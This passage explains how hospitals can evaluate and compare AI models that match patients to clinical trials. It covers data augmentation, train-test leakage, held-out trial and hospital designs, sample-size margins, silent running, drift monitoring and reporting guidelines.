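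Local shorthand can also cause errors. One sample note in the self-harm study describes cuts from "2/7 ago", which in Australian notes means two days ago. A model that read it as a date could misjudge a time window by months. Staff could add a list of local abbreviations to a prompt, but a fine-tuned model would learn them only if they appeared often enough in its labelled notes.

Paraphrasing an ambiguous criterion also doesn't clarify it, because it only adds more versions of the same unclear rule. Two of San Antonio's three false positives were patients with Lewy body disease whom the matcher classified as having psychosis related to Alzheimer's disease. Syed and colleagues attribute such mistakes partly to inconsistently worded criteria. A clearer definition might prevent them, but someone running the trial has to supply it.

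### When augmentation is still worth using

Augmentation makes the most sense for small models, because large ones can often do the task without it. Privacy used to be a strong reason to choose a small model, but hospitals can now run fairly large ones on their own computers. In San Antonio, a 7-billion-parameter model ran on four GPUs, and the 27-billion-parameter versions of TrialJev run on one powerful GPU.

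Fine-tuning a smaller model does not always save money over prompting a large one. The 2025 review cites a fine-tuned model with 14 billion parameters that cost $0.17 per patient-trial pair, compared with $6.18 for GPT-4. Training it cost $2,688, which the savings would cover after about 450 pairs. But another team made GPT-4 cheaper than the smaller model by reducing its cost from $15.88 to $0.02 per patient, partly by sending it only selected passages.

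Speed matters more when a hospital wants to screen all its patients for many trials. Checking 10,000 patients against 250 trials means 2.5 million patient-trial pairs. TrialJev's largest models take 0.18 seconds per pair, so they would need about five days on one GPU. Prompted models that explained their answers took at least 7 seconds per pair, so the same work would take them more than 200 days. Real records are longer than the test descriptions, so both would take longer in practice. A hospital could use a small, fast model to rank the patients and a larger one to examine the most promising.

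The smallest model in that study does need training. With prompting alone, it did no better than a program that always answered "eligible", but fine-tuning on labels from human assessors raised its accuracy to 74%. A hospital without such labels could generate training examples, though the gain would depend on how closely they resembled its own records.

Augmentation is also useful for rare facts, because few notes mention them. Finding 200 examples of self-harm at Latrobe by labelling notes at random would mean reading about 11,800 notes, or 235 hours of work. GPT-4 wrote thousands of examples of social problems for about $90, but they lacked any hospital's local wording. A hospital could instead use a prompted model to find likely cases in its real notes, have staff check them, and train the small model on the results. Staff would also need to label a random sample, because the search would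 miss any cases the prompted model didn't recognise.

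## How can a hospital check a model on its own patients and trials?

A hospital can test a model that matches patients to trials by having experts label some of its own patients and comparing their labels with the model's. The result is useful only if the training data excludes whatever will be new when staff use the model, whether that is the patients, the trial or the hospital.

### How random splits leak

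Dividing the labelled patient-criterion pairs at random is the easiest way to make a test set, but it nearly always puts the same criterion in both the training and the test data, because each criterion belongs to many pairs. *TREEMENT* used 397,321 pairs and 12,445 criteria, or about 32 pairs per criterion. If a random fifth of the pairs go into the test set, a test pair whose criterion has only three pairs has a 96% chance of sharing that criterion with a training pair. With 32 pairs, this is practically certain. The same patients also end up in both sets, because each patient belongs to many pairs too.

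Biologists who predict which proteins interact have the same problem, because their data also come in pairs. *SPRINT* describes work by Park and Marcotte, who found that programs did much better on test proteins that had also appeared in training. In nearly all earlier test sets, both proteins in a pair had appeared in training, but such pairs made up only 19.2% of a large database of human protein interactions.

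Training examples that resemble the test cases can inflate a model's score even after exact copies are removed. *Information leakage in enzyme-substrate prediction* tested programs that predict which molecules an enzyme acts on. One of them, FusionESP, had an AUC of 0.955 on the usual split. This fell to 0.724 when the test molecules were absent from the training data, and to 0.550, close to chance, when they were also unlike any training molecule.

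Developers should split the data into training and test sets first and then rewrite only the training criteria, so that versions of one rule don't end up in both sets. *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL* describes software that uses clustering to reduce this kind of overlap in biological data, such as similar molecules appearing in both sets. The same approach could work for paraphrased criteria.

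Information about test patients can also leak through the worked examples in a model's prompt. *Prompting is not enough* (2026) checked a system that rated recordings of children's medical visits. For 3 of the 21 recordings, the prompt could include a labelled example from the same patient, because the software excluded only the recording under test.

### Holding out trials and hospitals

In a leave-one-trial-out test, developers remove every pair that involves one trial, train on the rest and test on the removed trial, then repeat this for each trial. The training data must also exclude the test patients. When Li and colleagues did this with five Mayo Clinic trials, macro-F1 fell more sharply than AUC. The model could still rank patients to some extent, but its cut-off suited the new trial poorly. A hospital should report both measures because a sharper fall in macro-F1 can indicate a poor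 cut-off, which a few labelled patients may be enough to correct.

Some criteria in the trial left out of training, such as a minimum age of 18, will closely resemble criteria in the training data. This overlap is realistic because new trials reuse standard criteria. Scoring familiar and unfamiliar criteria separately would show how well the matcher handles new wording.

A leave-one-hospital-out test works the same way, with one hospital's records removed. Neither test measures how the model performs when the trial and the hospital are both new. A crossed design covers that case by scoring one trained model on all four combinations of seen and new trials and hospitals. The F1 scores below are invented.

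| | Trials in the training data | New trial |
|---|---|---|
| Home hospital, new patients | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| New hospital | 0.78 | 0.60 |

The score drops by 0.10 when only the trial is new and by 0.07 when only the hospital is new, but it drops by 0.25 when both are new, which is 0.08 more than the two separate drops combined. This could happen if the new trial depends on a fact that the new hospital records in unfamiliar words.

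A hospital can also score an augmented model in the same four situations to see which accuracy losses the augmentation reduces. Training on rewritten criteria should mainly improve accuracy on the new trial, and training on notes in varied styles should mainly improve it at the new hospital.

The design requires trials that recruit at both hospitals and experts who apply the same labelling rules at each. Developers should also rotate which trial they hold out, so that every trial contributes to both columns. Otherwise, the effect of a trial's difficulty could be mistaken for the effect of its novelty, as may have happened in the LLM-PTM study.

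### How many patients and trials are enough?

For recall, only the truly eligible patients count towards the sample size, n. The approximate 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(recall × (1 − recall) ÷ n)

With 100 eligible patients and a measured recall of 85%, the margin of error is 7 percentage points, so the true recall could plausibly be from 78% to 92%. Halving the margin takes four times as many eligible patients, or 400.

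Finding eligible patients takes a lot of time. In San Antonio, 11 of 149 patients were eligible. At that rate, a hospital would have to label about 1,350 patients to find 100 eligible ones, which would take 450 hours at 20 minutes each. Finding 400 would take about 1,800 hours.

The formula is unreliable for very small samples. With 9 of 11 eligible patients found, it gives an upper limit of 105%. Syed and colleagues used the Wilson method, whose upper limit cannot exceed 100%.

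More patients make the result more precise for the trials in the test, but they say little about the next trial. If recall varies between trials with a standard deviation of b, the standard error of the average recall, r, over T equally large trials is roughly:

standard error = √(b² ÷ T + r(1 − r) ÷ N)

N is the total number of eligible patients. Adding patients shrinks only the second term. The table uses assumed values of 0.85 for r and 0.10 for b, and its margins are adjusted for the small number of trials.

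| Trials | Eligible patients per trial | Total eligible patients | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 13 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 12 points |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 6 points |

Using ten times as many patients barely narrows the margin, while spreading the original 500 over 20 trials more than halves it. Counting pairs is even more misleading, because one patient and one trial can supply 25 of them. The real spread may also be larger than 0.10, since the unaugmented network's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.23 across the six stroke trials that Yuan and colleagues used.

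Testing on only a few trials can also easily miss occasional serious failures. If a matcher works on all five trials in a test, it could still fail on up to 45% of similar trials, at 95% confidence. If it works on all 20 trials in a larger test, that limit falls to 14%.

A test with many trials but few patients can reveal kinds of error, but it gives little evidence of how often they would occur in other patients. For example, *Assessment of Zero-Shot Large Language Model (LLM) Assisted Clinical Trial Matching Processes* (Weng, Yalamaddi and colleagues, 2026) compared a prompted model with human searchers for a single pancreatic cancer patient.

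### Test sets that mislead

Synthetic patients can make matching too easy. *TrialMatchAI* used a test set of "Ideal Candidates", whose profiles the researchers generated from the trials. These profiles probably share more vocabulary with the criteria than many real notes do.

Choosing real notes by keyword has a similar effect, as in the parole and probation study. A search for "stroke" would leave out anyone whose notes say only "left MCA infarct". A random sample of the patients the matcher will screen avoids this.

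Public text may already be in a model's training data. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* raises this concern about test data in radiology, and it also applies to public trial registries. The encoder that Yuan and colleagues used had been pretrained on about 2 million MIMIC-III notes, so those notes would not be new to it. The safest test uses the hospital's private notes and trials registered after the model's training ended.

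If a hospital uses past recruitment decisions as labels, a matcher's correct matches count as errors when staff overlooked those patients. Manual screening in San Antonio accepted five patients, four of them correctly, while the matcher accepted 12, nine of them correctly. Had the manual decisions served as the labels, at least five of the matcher's nine correct matches would have counted as errors, and its precision would have been at most 42% instead of 75%.

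A model can do well on average but badly at one hospital, on one trial or for one group of patients. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* evaluates TrialGPT 2.0, a successor to TrialGPT that ranks trials for each patient. In 91% of 188 cases from four organisations, its top ten included a trial that doctors recommended. But 144 of the cases came from one organisation, the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. If the system had succeeded in 140 of those, its success rate in the other 44 would have been only about 70%.

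Small patient groups need separate scores, reported with their wide margins of error. If 20 of the 100 eligible patients in a test are aged over 80, a recall of 0.85 for that group has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

The 91% also doesn't measure recall, because doctors reviewed only trials the system had highly recommended. At the National Cancer Institute, doctors labelled all nine available trials for each of 100 patients. TrialGPT 2.0 highly recommended 103 of the 118 suitable patient-trial pairs, a recall of 87%. This figure may be slightly too high, because one of the three initial labels for each pair came from a doctor who had the system's output.

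### Comparing models with and without augmentation

For a fair comparison, developers should train two versions of a model, changing only the augmented data. They should try the same number of settings for each version, choose the best settings using trials outside the test set, and train both versions for the same number of weight updates. They should then test both on the same patients, with the criteria in their original wording.

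The hospital can also train a third version on criteria that have been translated into another language and back, which takes little extra work. If it does as well as the version trained on a language model's rewrites, varied wording from any source may be enough. To test generated notes, the hospital can compare a model trained on them with one trained on real local notes, using as many real notes as staff could label in the time it takes to check the generated ones.

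Each version also needs several training runs with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. These runs show how much results vary because of randomness in training, but not how much they vary between trials. If each of the six stroke trials counts as one observation, Yuan and colleagues' average F1 gain of 0.046 has a 95% margin of error of 0.071, so the true average gain for similar trials could be zero.

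### Silent running and the patients a matcher rejects

In silent running, the matcher screens current patients while staff recruit as usual without seeing its output. Researchers then compare the matcher's list of patients with the staff's. Unlike a test on past records, this can show whether notes arrive in time and whether the software works with the live record system.

The closest documented example is TrialGPT 2.0's run alongside a tumour board at the University of Illinois from February to July 2026. For each of 27 cases, staff and the system searched for trials separately. The run was not fully silent, because the board used both lists to choose its final recommendations.

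| Found by | Final recommendations |
|---|---|
| TrialGPT 2.0 only | 37 |
| Both | 8 |
| Staff only | 9 |

The system more than tripled the number of recommended trials, from 17 to 54, but it found only 8 of the 17 that staff had found (47%, 95% interval 26% to 69%). It rejected one patient for a trial of first-line treatments because the record showed earlier chemotherapy. Doctors knew that the patient had received the chemotherapy after a misdiagnosis and that the lung tumour itself was effectively untreated.

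Comparing lists cannot reveal suitable patients whom both the staff and the matcher missed. To estimate their number, experts have to review some of the rejected patients. Suppose a matcher screens 2,000 patients and accepts 200, of whom 120 are truly eligible. Staff then review a random 300 of the 1,800 it rejected and find three eligible patients. That suggests 18 missed patients in total:

estimated recall = 120 ÷ (120 + 18) = 87%

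The estimate is rough, because three missed patients in a sample of 300 could mean anywhere from about 4 to 52 missed overall, and so a recall between 70% and 97%. Staff can improve the estimate by reviewing more of the patients just below the cut-off, where both of San Antonio's misses were, and weighting the results to correct for the extra reviews. They still need a random sample of the low scores, because a matcher that misreads a note can give an eligible patient a very low score.

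Reviewers should judge a mix of patients the matcher accepted and rejected, without knowing its decisions, which might influence them. If reviewers find eligible patients the matcher rejected, staff can still offer them the trial.

### Monitoring after changes

A new note template, coding system or AI scribe can suddenly change a matcher's input. Tamang and colleagues recommend evaluating models continually, but labelling new patients every week would be too expensive. A hospital can instead track figures that need no labels, such as the share of patients accepted and the share of "unknown" answers for each criterion.

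Suppose a matcher screens 400 patients a week and normally accepts 5% of them, or 20. The weekly count will vary by chance, but will usually stay between 7 and 33 (three standard deviations either way). If a new template halves the acceptance rate, the expected count falls to 10, which is within that range and would not raise an alarm. Over four weeks, the normal range is 54 to 106, so a total of 40 would be clearly unusual. For a trial with few candidates, detecting the same change could take months, so staff should label a fresh sample whenever they know a template or code list has changed.

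Changes to the matcher need a different check, which is to rerun it on a fixed set of labelled patients. This can detect errors caused by a new model or prompt, but not by new note templates, because the notes in the set stay the same. The TrialGPT 2.0 paper says that a substantive change to the model, prompts, search method, trial list or local matching rules creates a new version, which needs to be revalidated locally before clinical use.

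### What to report

The current reporting guideline for language model studies is TRIPOD-LLM, which extends the TRIPOD+AI guideline for prediction models. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, set out 19 main items and 50 subitems, some of which apply only to certain kinds of study. An expert panel meets every three months to consider updates, so researchers should cite the version they used.

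To expose the problems described above, researchers should report the sources of the training, tuning and test data separately, with the dates of the oldest and newest text. They should also explain how they chose any cut-off, what data they used to write the prompts, how many people labelled the data, and how well those people agreed.

The checklist covers reporting and does not prescribe how to design a test. It was also written for healthcare in general, so it has no item on whether the same trial criteria appear in training and testing. A report on a model that matches patients to trials should add the number of hospitals, trials, patients and distinct criteria in each part of the data, and state how many of each appear in more than one part.

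Hospitals that randomly assign patients to a matcher or to manual screening also need guidance on reporting the trial. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* proposes extending CONSORT-AI, the reporting guideline for trials of AI systems, so that researchers would specify the whole system, not only the algorithm's version.
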